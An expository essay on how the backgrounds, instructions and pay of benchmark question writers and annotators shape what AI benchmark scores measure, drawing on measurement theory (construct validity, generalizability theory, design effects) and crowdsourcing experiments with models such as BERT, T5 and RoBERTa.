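# How the background of question writers and annotators affects what AI benchmarks measure

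## What a benchmark measures and who makes it

An AI benchmark is a set of questions or tasks with accepted answers. Researchers give the questions to an AI model, compare its responses with the accepted answers, and report the share it got right as a score. There are benchmarks for school mathematics, law, medicine, programming, truthfulness and safety, and developers use them to compare models. For every benchmark, people chose the topics, wrote the questions, settled the answers and checked the result. Each of these people has a background, which here means their age, gender, ethnicity, country, language and professional training. Different people would surely have written different questions, but it is much harder to establish whether the scores would have meant something different.

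An item is one question or task together with its accepted answer, called the answer key. The question writer composes the item, and may be a language model working from a person's instructions. An annotator labels or rates material that someone else wrote, for instance by marking online comments as offensive or harmless. A validator checks an item and its key, before or after release. One person can do several of these jobs. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote every question and reference answer in *TruthfulQA*, a set of 817 questions about popular misconceptions, and then judged by hand whether the models' answers were true. They also trained a language model on those judgements to grade further answers automatically, so their sense of what counts as true could affect the grades of answers they never saw.

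A construct is the ability or quality that a benchmark's makers want to measure, such as mathematical reasoning or knowledge of the law. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) defines it as a theoretical quantity that, unlike a person's height, nobody can measure directly. A score is only evidence about the construct, and construct validity is how well the evidence supports reading the score as a measure of it. The psychologist Samuel Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a property of what the scores mean, not of the test itself. The same set of items can therefore measure one construct well and another poorly.

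Messick named two major threats to validity. Construct underrepresentation occurs when a test is too narrow and leaves out part of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when something other than the construct raises or lowers scores. For example, a test of subject knowledge that requires a lot of reading can be too hard for people who read poorly, and a reading test can be too easy for people who already know the passage. Messick held that both threats are present in every test, so the useful question is how large they are.

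A common check is whether benchmarks for the same construct agree with each other (convergent validity) and agree less with benchmarks for other things (discriminant validity). This check is useful, but if similar people wrote all the mathematics benchmarks, the scores might agree partly because the writers shared assumptions.

### One item, four points of entry

A benchmark of general legal knowledge might include the question "What is the legal drinking age?", with 21 marked as the correct answer. The background of the people who make the benchmark can affect it at four points.

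A question writer's background first affects the choice of content. A writer who grew up in the United States may think of the drinking age early when asked for a well-known legal rule. A writer from a country that bans alcohol entirely, or sets no minimum age, would probably start with a different rule. One such item does no harm, but hundreds drawn from the same familiar rules would leave large parts of the law untested, which is called construct underrepresentation.

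The influence of a writer's country depends on the type of question. In *INCLUDE-2.0*, a collection of more than 220,000 exam questions in 91 languages, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) separate "region-agnostic" questions, such as those in pure mathematics or physics, from "region-conditional" ones, whose correct answer changes with the place. Their examples of the second type include speed limits and voting ages, and the drinking age also fits. They also point out that a question's language doesn't identify the country when several countries share that language. The writer's country might therefore influence the topic and phrasing of a physics question but hardly its answer, whereas it can influence all three in a question about the drinking age.

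The second point is the item's wording, which names no country. An American writer may not notice the gap because the question feels complete, while someone used to writing for readers abroad might add "in the United States" without thinking about it. Writers can also leave the place out deliberately. *MAPLE* (2026), a project on questions whose answers depend on locale, instructed a language model to write under-specified multiple-choice questions whose correct answer changes with the place. That test is about the ambiguity. The drinking-age item is ambiguous by accident, but a reader can't tell from the text of a question whether its ambiguity is deliberate.

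To arrive at the answer key's 21, a person must know a fact and also apply several answer conventions. These are unstated rules about what counts as a proper answer, such as a unit, a default assumption or a level of precision. The most obvious one here is that "legal" means legal in the United States, since most countries set the age at 18. The key is also questionable within the United States. According to NHTSA's *Minimum Drinking Age Laws*, a 1999 fact sheet from the US road-safety agency, the federal act of 1984 required states to set 21 as the minimum age for buying alcohol and possessing it in public, but did not require them to forbid drinking below that age. Ballotpedia's *National Minimum Drinking Age Act* lists five states that ban consumption under 21, while others permit it in certain circumstances, such as in the presence of parents. In Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands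 the age is 18. A German validator could therefore reject the key because of nationality and an American alcohol lawyer because of professional training, and they would propose different corrections.

TruthfulQA, a real benchmark, has a very similar question with a different reference answer. The appendix to *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), a paper on making a language model's answers more truthful, lists the question "How old do you need to be to purchase alcohol?" with the reference answer "It depends on which country you are in". The model under test gave the age for the United States, 21.

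Background last enters when a person or program judges the responses. If a model answers the drinking-age question with "Which country do you mean?", an automatic check for the string "21" gives it no credit. Yet *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026), an audit of the countries whose rules chatbots take for granted, recommends a similar response, either asking for the location or stating the assumed scope at the start of the answer. *WildSEEK* (2026), an evaluation of how models handle requests for information, has a similar grading rule. If nothing in the query indicates the United States, a response that defaults to American law or institutions scores 0 unless it says prominently that the information is specific to the US or prompts the user to check local rules. A grader who applied that rule to the drinking-age question could fail a bare "21", which the answer key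 counts as correct.

Suppose two models know the drinking age of every country equally well, but one assumes the user is American and the other asks where the user lives. The benchmark gives credit only to the first. The difference in their scores does not reflect legal knowledge, so for this benchmark it is construct-irrelevant variance. If the difference would shrink or reverse with items by other writers, it is also a writer effect, which is a difference in scores that follows from who wrote the items. Measurement theory has a formal account of such effects.

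Having more people check the answer key may not help, because ten American validators might all approve it. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) observe in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, that a benchmark can be reliable and still cover too little of its construct. A panel with mixed backgrounds would at least produce label variation (disagreement between annotators about the same material), which would show that the item needs a second look.

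One reasonable objection is that the benchmark's makers may have wanted to know how well a model serves American users, who seldom name their country when they ask about the law. In that case the American default is part of the construct, and the model that asks for the location is at fault. Messick called deciding what counts as irrelevant "tricky and contentious", and thought it depended on the quality of the evidence and arguments in each case. Nobody can tell whether a writer's background distorted an item from the item alone, because that also depends on what the score was for.

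### What is not background

An odd item or a wrong key is weak evidence of background, because other causes produce the same symptoms.

Question writers differ in their individual habits. Some prefer short questions, some like trick questions, and two lawyers from the same city may differ in this as much as any two people. If a study has only one writer from each country, researchers cannot distinguish a national difference from a personal one. They need several writers per group, and the groups must differ from each other more than writers within the same group do.

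Instructions and pay also matter, possibly a great deal. A writer told to produce questions with a single number as the answer will tend towards the bare drinking-age item, whatever their nationality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from mathematics. The question writers for GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, worked from a varied set of starting prompts. The writers of AIME, a school competition that bars calculators, chose numbers that suit arithmetic by hand, so scores on a benchmark that reuses those problems cannot predict how well a model handles larger numbers. Neither feature comes from the writers' nationality or age. Pay can also affect the questions, since a fixed fee per item rewards quick, simple ones. These conditions often vary with the writers' background, which makes the effects hard to separate. If a project hires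 lawyers by the hour and crowd workers by the item, any difference between their questions could come from their training or from how they were paid.

Carelessness is the third rival explanation, and TruthfulQA gives some idea of how common it is. Lin and colleagues showed an outside validator 100 of their questions, each with one true and one false reference answer, and asked which was true. The validator disagreed with them on 7%. A second outsider answered 250 questions with internet access and a suggested two minutes for each, and Lin and colleagues marked 6% of those answers false. They suspected that both outsiders had made some simple mistakes, for example because they were short of time, and that the figures therefore overstate real disagreement. With only one person in each role, they could not check this. More time and a second look should remove most slips. Disagreements that come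 from background should remain, and people who share that background should disagree in the same direction.

These distinctions overlap somewhat. Professional training works partly by instilling habits, and the person who writes the instructions also has a background. MAPLE, for example, used a model to write its questions, but people decided that the instructions should call for public facts that one could plausibly learn from English-language news between 2010 and 2024.

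### Where the items come from

How much of this applies to benchmarks in general depends on how people make them, which Bean and colleagues describe best. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model screened out all but 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then read those and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. Each paper had one reviewer, who answered a fixed list of questions about it.

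Two reviewers independently coded a random sample of 46 of the papers, and their agreement indicates how far to trust the results. Kappa measures this agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The mean kappa over 30 questions was a modest .524, but it varied widely between questions.

| What the reviewers recorded | Finding | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the items (a benchmark can have several) | 43.3% handcrafted; 42.6% from existing benchmarks; 38.2% from human exams or other existing sources; 31.2% generated by language models | .561 |
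| Method of scoring | 81.3% used exact matching, at least in part | .512 |
| Whether the definition of the construct is contested | 47.8% of the definitions given | .317 |
| Whether the makers offered evidence of validity | 53.4% did | .305 |
| How the makers selected items | 12.3% relied only on data that was readily accessible | .122 |
| Whether the paper defines its construct | 78.2% did | .073 |

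The figures on sources are among the more reliable ones, and they matter most here. The most common source of items was the benchmark's own authors, who wrote them by hand. These writers are largely academic and industrial AI researchers, unless the authors brought in others. Items taken from existing benchmarks and exams reflect the choices of earlier writers. Only 33.6% of the benchmarks drew on a single source, so a typical score mixes items from several kinds of writer, which makes it harder to trace any effect to one of them.

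When a program grades by exact matching, no person reads the response, and the judgement a human grader might have exercised has already gone into the answer key. A qualified answer to the drinking-age question would be marked wrong if it didn't match the key, even if a human grader might have accepted it.

The figures in the weaker rows are uncertain. Two reviewers who read the same paper agreed on whether it defined its construct barely more often than chance would predict, so the 78.2% is close to a guess. The share of contested definitions is uncertain for a second reason, which is that the appendix lists 225 benchmarks with contested definitions and 203 with widely agreed ones. Those counts would put the contested share slightly above half instead of slightly below. The data support no estimate more precise than "about half", which is still a large share. When experts cannot agree on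 what "reasoning" or "harmlessness" means, the people who write the items decide in practice, so their background probably matters most in these cases.

The review by Bean and colleagues cannot show whether question writers' backgrounds affect what a benchmark measures, because it did not record those backgrounds. It did record whether a paper's authors worked in universities or in industry. The checklist it proposes for future benchmarks includes describing the demographics of any human raters, but not of question writers. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

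Other evidence has to fill the gap, and each kind has limits. Measurement theory can predict the pattern a writer effect would leave in the scores, but not whether a given benchmark has one. Experiments that vary the writer can establish cause only for the people and tasks they include. Experiments that keep the problem and vary the wording show how much the wording matters, but not who would have chosen it. Surveys of annotators and studies of specialists reveal where groups disagree, though these disagreements may not change any model's score. Auditors of published benchmarks can find wrong answer keys and neglected regions, usually without learning who was responsible. Studies that compare groups of judges do measure effects on model rankings, but they cover how people judge responses rather than how they write items. Statistical tests for differential item functioning check whether an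 item is harder for one group than for another of equal overall ability. They can identify a suspect item but can't explain the difference.

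## What measurement theory predicts

Schools had this problem long before AI developers did, because two examiners can set quite different exams on the same syllabus. In 1972 the psychologist Lee Cronbach and three colleagues published a statistical framework for such problems, called generalizability theory. It treats a student's mark on one exam as a sample, useful mainly as a guide to the marks the student would get on other exams the school would have accepted in its place. An analyst using the theory lists the conditions of the test that could have been different, called facets, such as the questions, the question writer or the marker, and estimates how much each affects the scores.

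On an AI benchmark, the test-takers are models, and two of the facets are the items and their writers. The benchmark's makers sample items by finding some writers and collecting a batch from each. A model's result on one item then has five parts.

| Part | What it describes | Effect on a comparison of models |
|---|---|---|
| Model | How well the model does on all items that would have been acceptable | This is what the benchmark is for |
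| Writer | How hard this writer's items are for models in general | Moves all scores together |
| Item | How hard this item is compared with the writer's others | Moves all scores together |
| Model-by-writer | Whether this model does unusually well or badly on this writer's items | Can change the ranking |
| Remainder | Whatever is peculiar to this model on this item, including luck | Noise, which shrinks with more items |

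An analyst with results for many models on items by many writers can estimate the variance of each part of a score, which is how much that part differs from one model, writer or item to the next.

A writer effect does damage or not depending on which part it belongs to and what people do with the score. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, separates relative error, which changes the order of the things being scored, from absolute error, which also includes shifts common to all of them. Kishore's tutorial is about language models that mark students' writing, but the formulas carry over. With W writers who each supply k items, and V for variance:

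relative error = V(model-by-writer) / W + V(remainder) / (W × k)

absolute error = relative error + V(writer) / W + V(item) / (W × k)

Suppose one team's items are harder, so every model scores ten points lower on them. A leaderboard that uses these items shows lower scores but ranks the models in the same order. The shift matters when someone relies on the score itself, such as a company that only deploys models scoring above 80%.

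Raters can differ greatly in how strict they are. When practitioners rated the items of *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on second-language teaching, these differences accounted for 27–33% of the variance in their ratings. Practitioners from different professional backgrounds rated the items similarly, so the differences in strictness seem to have been mostly personal. However, strictness was the only rater effect in the analysis, so any tendency of some raters to favour particular kinds of item would have been counted as residual variance.

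### When the ranking reverses

Imagine that two pools of writers, A and B, contribute items to a benchmark, and that two models score as follows.

| | Pool A's items | Pool B's items | Even mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| Model Q | 72% | 70% | 71% |

Suppose two pools of writers, A and B, supply a benchmark's items. Model P scores 80% on items from pool A and 60% on items from pool B, while model Q scores 72% and 70%. If each pool supplies half the items, Q leads by 71% to 70%. If pool A supplies a share *a* of the items, P scores 60 + 20*a* and Q scores 70 + 2*a*, so P leads when *a* is greater than 10/18, or about 56%. On a 500-item benchmark split evenly between the pools, replacing 28 of pool B's items with items from pool A would put P ahead, even if every question is well written and every answer key is correct.

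The order reverses because of the model-by-writer part. P does 4.5 points better on pool A's items, and 4.5 points worse on pool B's, than one would predict from the averages for the models and the pools, and Q does the opposite. Pool A's items are also 11 points easier on average (76% against 65%), but if that were the only difference between the pools, Q would lead by one point on both, and so on any mix.

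P and Q could be the two models from the drinking-age example, where P assumes the user is American. Pool A's writers would then expect the American answer, and pool B's writers would expect a model to notice that the question doesn't name a country.

Many interactions are less harmful than this one. If P beats Q by 98% to 96% on an easy pool and by 80% to 60% on a hard one, the size of P's lead depends on the pool, partly because no model can score above 100%. Item response models reduce this problem by using a scale without an upper limit. P still beats Q on every mix of the two pools, because a reversal requires each model to be ahead on one of them.

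### Why more items may not help

Benchmark makers often respond to noisy scores by adding items. This increases k in the formula for relative error, which shrinks the remainder. It doesn't change V(model-by-writer) / W, which only more writers can reduce.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured the same limit for another facet, the language models that judge other models' answers. The study used 350,000 judgements and a reliability scale on which 1 means that all the variance in scores reflects real differences between models. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions usually graded by a language model, two judges with 30 items were as reliable (0.75) as one judge with 77 items. With one judge, reliability would stay below 0.80 however many items were added. The same algebra applies to question writers, though these figures don't transfer to them.

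The limit on a single judge's reliability also depended heavily on the procedure. It rose to 0.986 when judges picked the better of two answers instead of marking each one. The model-by-writer part could likewise be negligible on one benchmark and large on another, and it's impossible to tell which from theory alone.

Background enters as a further layer. If writers who share a background tend to produce items that suit the same models, the interaction has a part that belongs to the background and a part that belongs to the individual. With B backgrounds and W writers in total, evenly divided:

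relative error = V(model-by-background) / B + V(model-by-writer within background) / W + V(remainder) / (W × k)

Recruiting more writers from the same background reduces the second and third terms but not the first. For a benchmark written by fifty American lawyers, B is 1. Two random halves of its items could produce the same ranking of models, while a benchmark written by lawyers in other countries produced a different one.

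Anand found this kind of grouping among the judges. In a separate test with five judges, those from different model families disagreed 2.17 times as much as those from the same family, so the judges on a panel were less independent than its size suggested. But mixing families did not reduce the number of judges required, which is a reason not to assume that a mixed group of writers needs fewer members.

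Kishore shows with simulated data that a consistency check can overstate reliability when it leaves out a source of error. When one model marked the same 120 learners' messages five times with the same prompt, the typical agreement between runs was .93. The reliability of a single mark was .74 when Kishore also counted differences among acceptable models and prompts as error. Comparing random halves of one team's items can overstate reliability in the same way, because both halves contain that team's habits.

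The background term is also the hardest to estimate, since few studies can include many backgrounds. Kishore's simulation used three models as markers, and the estimated variance between them was 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. A study of writers from three countries could likewise show how those three groups differ, but it would provide little evidence of how much a writer's country matters in general.

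Analysts treat a facet as fixed when these three groups are the ones of interest, and as random when the groups stand for a wider population. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) treats both essay tasks and raters as random, on the grounds that they are representative samples of all possible tasks and raters. That assumption is hard to defend for many AI benchmarks, since the most common question writers are the benchmark's own authors.

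### How many independent items there are

The usual standard error for a benchmark score treats every item as independent. Items by the same writer may not be, because they can share a topic, a style or an unstated assumption.

Suppose a benchmark has 500 items from 25 writers, so 20 from each, and a model's results on two items by the same writer have a correlation of 0.1. This is the intraclass correlation. It increases the variance of the model's average score by a factor known as the design effect:

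design effect = 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.9

The 500 items therefore carry about as much information as 500 / 2.9, or 172, independent items. If the model gets 70% right, the usual formula gives a standard error of 2.0 points, and the corrected formula gives 3.5. A set of 500 items could carry much more or less information than this, depending on how many people wrote it.

| Writers | Items from each | Design effect | Equivalent independent items | Standard error at 70% accuracy |
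|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 10.9 | 46 | 6.8 points |
| 25 | 20 | 2.9 | 172 | 3.5 points |
| 50 | 10 | 1.9 | 263 | 2.8 points |
| 100 | 5 | 1.4 | 357 | 2.4 points |
| 500 | 1 | 1.0 | 500 | 2.0 points |

If the 25 writers doubled their output to 1,000 items, the equivalent number would rise only from 172 to 204, and it could not exceed 250 however many items they wrote.

The value of 0.1 is only an illustration. The true correlation will vary between benchmarks, and it is zero if the writers make no difference. It also combines writer effects that can distort a comparison between models with effects that don't. When two models answer the same items, an analyst can compare them item by item, which cancels out any difficulty that a writer's items pose equally to both. The uncertainty in the ranking then depends on whether the *differences* between the models cluster by writer. If writers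 vary only in how difficult their items are for both models, 3.5 points is the right error for one model's score but overstates the uncertainty about which model is ahead.

To calculate any of this, researchers need results for each item. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) criticizes evaluators for routinely discarding these results once they have the overall score, and presents a public archive with more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 items. For the analysis here, researchers would also need to know who wrote each item.

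### Replacing the writer with rules

One remedy is to use more writers, and another is to give each writer less to decide. In 1970, John Bormuth of the University of Chicago pursued the second with rules for turning the sentences of a text into questions. Linn, in *Issues of Validity for Criterion-Referenced Measures* (1980), considered this one of the most comprehensive attempts of its kind, but cited a demonstration by Diederich that some of the resulting items were rather meaningless. Even the meaningful ones often seemed trivial compared with those of experienced writers. A later version by Patrick Finn used word frequencies to find the more informative sentences, which helped somewhat. Linn observed that complete definitions of what a test may contain were still rare and mostly covered narrow skills, especially arithmetic.

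Experiments from the same period suggest that the writer affects the items and that this effect is difficult to remove. Roid and Haladyna (1979) summarised their work for the US military in *Research on the Technology of Item Writing*. Several people wrote items on the same material by different methods, and students answered them. In one study, six writers produced questions on a unit from a children's wildlife magazine, and 364 elementary school students took them. When writers could word items freely, experienced item writers and teachers produced items that differed greatly in difficulty. Much of this depended on the wrong answers in multiple-choice questions. Mechanical rules for choosing them reduced the differences between writers but made the items too easy. Roid and Haladyna recommended that writers follow detailed specifications but keep some freedom over wording, and then try the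 items out on students.

Their summary gives no effect sizes and mostly concerns difficulty, which on its own would not change how test-takers rank. But in two experiments, results changed more between the tests before and after instruction on items with freely worded wrong answers than on items with mechanical ones. The choice of wrong answers apparently affected how well an item separated students who had learned the material from those who had not.

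Items need to be tried out because experts are poor at predicting how difficult they will be or how well they will distinguish strong candidates from weak ones. In *Subject Matter Experts' Assessment of Item Statistics*, Bejar gave subject experts extended training and asked them to predict both for items on a test of written English. They did not become very accurate at either, and could not pinpoint what made an item hard. A panel that judges two writers' questions equivalent by reading them may well be wrong.

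### Building the benchmark twice

In 1971, Cronbach suggested a more direct check, which Linn describes as a "duplicate-experiment". Two teams independently build tests from the same specification. The more equivalent the two tests are, the better the specification. Fitzpatrick, in *The Meaning of Content Validity*, wrote that ideally the same people's scores on the two tests should differ only by random or sampling error.

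This design suits AI models because they can take both versions without fatigue. Most of the extra work is in writing everything twice. If all models lose the same number of points on the second version, that version is just harder, and an analyst can correct for the difference. If the models' ranking changes by more than sampling error can explain, the specification has left open something that affects what the benchmark measures.

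Researchers need to allow for enough sampling error when they compare the two versions. Suppose each version has 500 items by 25 writers, with an intraclass correlation of 0.1 as before. Even if the teams are equivalent, a model's two scores could differ by almost 10 points (1.96 × √2 × 3.5) through sampling error alone. A calculation that ignores which writer produced each item would put this margin below 6 points, and a researcher relying on it would take an 8-point gap as evidence of a real difference between the teams.

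A good match can also mislead, because both teams may have made the same assumptions. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, writes of raters that "agreement on a distorted signal is agreement on distortion." Kishore built such a distortion into the simulated data by having the language models give longer messages higher marks than the human raters did. No check of reliability or agreement detected this bias, and because all the models shared it, it even made the marks look more reliable. Messick (1987), in *Validity*, accordingly required several lines of evidence for construct validity.

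Testing the effect of background would require several teams from each background being compared, for the same reason that one writer per country is not enough.

The result also depends on what the specification contains. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, summarise a scheme by Wallach and colleagues (2025) with four levels:

- The *background concept* is the range of meanings that people attach to a term such as "mathematical ability".
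- The *systematised concept* is one explicit definition for a given purpose.
- The *measurement instrument* is the test built to fit that definition, which for a benchmark includes the items, answer keys and scoring rules.
- The *measurements* are the resulting scores.

In their example, software engineers want to know how accurately a model does mathematics in a particular application, and cognitive scientists want to compare its mathematics with human thinking. If Cronbach's two teams were an engineering team and a psychology team, and were given only the term "mathematical ability", each would probably supply its own definition, and their benchmarks might disagree because they measure different constructs. If both teams were given the same systematised concept and their benchmarks still disagreed, the items would more likely be the cause. Kishore makes a similar distinction for prompts,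 in which a rewording that adds a new criterion creates a different instrument rather than another sample from the same one.

Mismatches between the levels also occur outside capability tests. According to Jacobs and Wallach (2021), fairness metrics often measure something other than what their makers say they measure.

### One true answer or several

The formulas so far treat disagreement between people as error. On this view, each item has one true answer, any other answer is a mistake, and more people or better checks will bring the result closer to the truth. The opposing position, perspectivism, holds that some disagreement is part of the construct. If a comment offends half of its readers, labeling it "not offensive" by a narrow vote discards information that the benchmark should keep.

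Both positions are right about some constructs, and a distinction in Beck (2020), *Ensuring content validity of psychological and educational tests*, helps sort them. Beck divides the questions that test developers ask experts into three kinds. Some have a true answer that people can check, such as whether the marked option in a multiple-choice item is correct. Others have a true answer that nobody yet knows, and Beck's example is the number of traffic accidents worldwide on a particular holiday. The rest ask for an opinion, such as how relevant or understandable an item is, and Beck thinks the answers to these cannot be true or false.

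The one-true-answer view clearly holds for arithmetic and for facts such as the drinking age in a named state on a named date. If annotators disagree about 17 × 23, at least one of them is wrong. The view also holds for questions whose answers are unknown, but a vote among experts on such a question only records what they believe, so benchmark makers would do better to omit it or mark its answer key as provisional. Perspectivism has the better case for offensiveness, helpfulness or good style, although a careless label is still a mistake. Beck argues that an average of such opinions rarely provides reliable information about an item's quality, and that when experts contradict each other there is almost never a criterion for choosing between them.

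A single benchmark item can depend on both facts and value judgments. For example, the answer to a question about a medical treatment may depend on survival rates and on how much a patient should value a longer life over a more comfortable one. If two doctors disagree about the survival rates, at least one of them is wrong, but they can disagree about the value judgment without either being mistaken.

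Benchmark makers can often turn an opinion into a checkable question by naming a population. People may not agree on whether a comment is offensive, but a survey can estimate what share of adults in India would find it offensive. Differences between respondents are then data, and the error comes from asking too few people or the wrong ones. This resembles treating a facet as fixed in generalizability theory. When Kishore treated the three marking models as the only ones of interest, their consistent disagreements counted as signal instead of error, and reliability rose from .93 to .98. The result then applied only to those three models' judgments, just as a score based on fixed groups of annotators applies only to those groups.

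Beck rejects a third position, that the construct is whatever the test measures, and associates a version of it with van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014). On that view, a new set of writers would always create a new construct, and a writer effect could never be an error. Beck objects that test developers start with at least a rough idea of what they want to measure and can compare the test with it. Cronbach and Meehl's 1955 definition, which Branford and Kraft quote, fits this answer because it requires construct validation when the test does not define the quality of interest.

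The choice between these positions partly depends on values. Messick criticised the traditional view of validity for neglecting the value implications of a score's meaning, and offensiveness labels have many such implications. If benchmark makers treat a minority's consistent judgement as error, adding annotators from the same population will only make the majority's answer look more certain.

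## Experiments that change who writes the questions

Generalizability theory shows how a model-by-writer interaction could distort a ranking. Researchers can test whether real benchmarks have this interaction by changing the writer, keeping the task the same and comparing the scores. Between 2019 and 2022, several teams did this with crowd workers, who write items for small payments on online platforms. The models these teams tested are long obsolete. More recent experiments mostly use language models as the writers.

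### Models that recognise the writer

A few crowd workers often write most of a dataset. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) asked whether a model could exploit this. They chose three datasets that recorded who wrote each item: OpenBookQA (5,457 science questions by 84 writers), CommonsenseQA (11,096 questions by 132 writers) and MNLI (402,517 sentence pairs by 380 writers). For MNLI, a writer reads a sentence and writes another that follows from it, contradicts it or does neither, and the model has to identify which. They tested BERT-base, a 2018 model that has to train on part of a dataset before it can answer questions from the rest.

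In the first experiment, the model received a label identifying the writer along with each question. The label would not improve accuracy if writers were interchangeable. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI, though the CommonsenseQA gain could be chance (p = 0.12).

Next they removed the labels and trained the model to identify the five most productive writers of each dataset from the text alone. They scored it with F1, which combines how many of a writer's items the model found with how often it was right when it named that writer, and has a maximum of 1. The model scored 0.76 to 0.91 for the CommonsenseQA writers, 0.8 for the person who wrote 24% of OpenBookQA, and below 0.5 for the MNLI writers.

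Then they tested the model on writers whose items it had never seen. For OpenBookQA they held out five groups of five less productive writers, and accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on random sets of the same size. The 23-point drop was measured on only about 44 questions, so its size is uncertain, but all five groups showed a large drop. Results for the other datasets were mixed, ranging from 9.5 points lower to 6.5 higher on CommonsenseQA and from 4.6 lower to 2.5 higher on MNLI.

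A model might do badly on a new writer's questions because they are hard or because it has not learned the writer's habits. To separate these explanations, Geva and colleagues held out one productive writer at a time, then moved 10%, 20% or 30% of that writer's questions into the training set, removing others to keep the set the same size. A few extra examples should not make hard questions much easier, but they would expose the model to the writer's habits. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points for all the writers tested. The test can't separate style from subject matter, though, since a writer may return to the same topics.

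On MNLI, the extra examples made almost no difference, so the gaps between its writers were probably due to differences in difficulty. Geva and colleagues suggest that the examples had so little effect because MNLI is far larger and its writers shared the work more evenly. Its most productive writer supplied less than 10% of the items, and the rest already included many styles for a model to train on.

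Developers now usually test models without first training them on items by the same writers, so the 23-point drop is a poor guide to current scores. The finding that writers have recognisable habits is still relevant, and it is a good reason to correct standard errors for the design effect.

### Habits that start with the instructions

Some of these habits come from the researchers who brief the writers. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) examined the instructions for 14 language benchmarks, which typically included a few sample questions. They identified the most common phrase in each set of samples. On average, 73% of the samples used it, as did about 61% of the items that crowd workers then wrote.

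In the part of the MC-TACO benchmark about how long events last, all three sample questions given to writers used the phrase "How long", and so did 87.6% of the finished items. Writers could have asked for "the duration of" an event but seldom did. In Quoref, which tests whether a model can tell who or what a passage refers to, workers used one particular way of asking for a name in almost 60% of the finished items, compared with about 36% of the samples. Parmar and colleagues compared items that people wrote for these two benchmarks with and without samples. The favoured phrases were much rarer without samples, which is good evidence that the samples caused the pattern.

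The effect on scores was smaller and shrank as models grew. On the six benchmarks with results for both sizes of T5, a language model from 2020, the smaller version averaged 5.2 F1 points higher on items with the favoured phrase than on other items. The larger version averaged only 1.4 points higher, and on three of the six it did better on the other items. Even the larger T5 is tiny compared with current models, so familiar phrasing probably inflates today's scores very little. But a benchmark whose questions are nearly all phrased the same way can still leave out part of what it is meant to measure, however capable the model.

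Recruiting a wider range of writers may not be enough to diversify a benchmark. If they all receive the same few sample items, they may write similar questions, and the background of whoever chose the samples could matter more than the writers' own backgrounds.

### Training the writers

In *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) compared four ways of managing question writers in a randomised trial. The writers were crowd workers in the United States, Britain and Canada, who all read passages and wrote multiple-choice questions about them. One group did only this, and a second also explained the reasoning each question required. The other two groups took a tutorial and did three practice rounds, getting feedback after each and losing their weakest writers. Researchers graded all the work of one of these groups. In the other,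 they graded only the first practice round, and the best crowd workers graded the rest.

Each protocol produced about 1,500 questions. A low model score could mean that the questions were hard or that they were ambiguous, so Nangia and colleagues had ten people answer a sample from each set. They then measured how far models scored below people on the questions where everyone agreed.

| Protocol | Questions with unanimous answers | Human lead over RoBERTa | Human lead over UnifiedQA |
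|---|---|---|---|
| Writing only | 340 | 7.0 points | 2.9 points |
| Written explanations | 307 | 5.5 points | 2.9 points |
| Feedback mostly from crowd workers | 277 | 9.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Feedback from researchers | 271 | 13.9 points | 6.7 points |

Feedback from researchers roughly doubled the gap between people and both models, which were strong systems at the time. This result depends on excluding the questions that people disagreed about. Over the whole sample, UnifiedQA trailed people by 3.0 points on the feedback questions and by 3.3 points on the baseline questions, because people also found the feedback questions harder.

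Feedback from other crowd workers was less effective, probably because they graded inconsistently. Their agreement was 0.33, compared with 0.65 for the researchers, on a scale similar to kappa. An item response analysis with 90 models also suggests that crowd feedback was less effective, because the questions in the crowd-graded group became harder mainly after the first practice round, which researchers graded.

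The protocols also changed what the questions measured. When RoBERTa saw the passage and the four possible answers but not the question, it still picked the right answer on 69.9% of the baseline items and 52.0% of the items from the group with researchers' feedback. Both figures are well above the 25% expected from guessing, so a good part of a model's score came from spotting likely answers instead of understanding the question, though this part was smaller when researchers had trained the writers.

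UnifiedQA beat RoBERTa on all four sets, but its margin on the unanimous questions varied with the protocol, from 2.6 to 8.2 points. Only a fifth of the workers who finished the tutorial reached the final round, so the trial can't show whether the researchers taught people to write better questions or kept those who already did.

In *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?* (2021), Parrish, Huang and colleagues gave experts a more active role. They used the same task as MNLI and divided 121 crowd workers into three groups of similar ability. One group worked without expert help for five weekly rounds. For the other two, linguists checked each round's items for patterns that gave away the answer. They then banned certain words and paid small bonuses for optional challenges, such as writing a sentence that shared no content words with the original. One of these two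 groups could also talk to the linguists in a chatroom.

By the fifth round, a version of RoBERTa trained on MNLI correctly answered 87% of the baseline items, 82% of those from the group with linguists, and 84% of those from the group that also had the chatroom. But the groups already differed in the first round, before the linguists had intervened, with scores of 84%, 82% and 86%. The baseline items became easier for the model over time, while those from the first linguist group did not. The linguists may have done more to prevent a drift towards easy patterns than to make the items harder. The chatroom nearly doubled the experts' hours without any measurable benefit.

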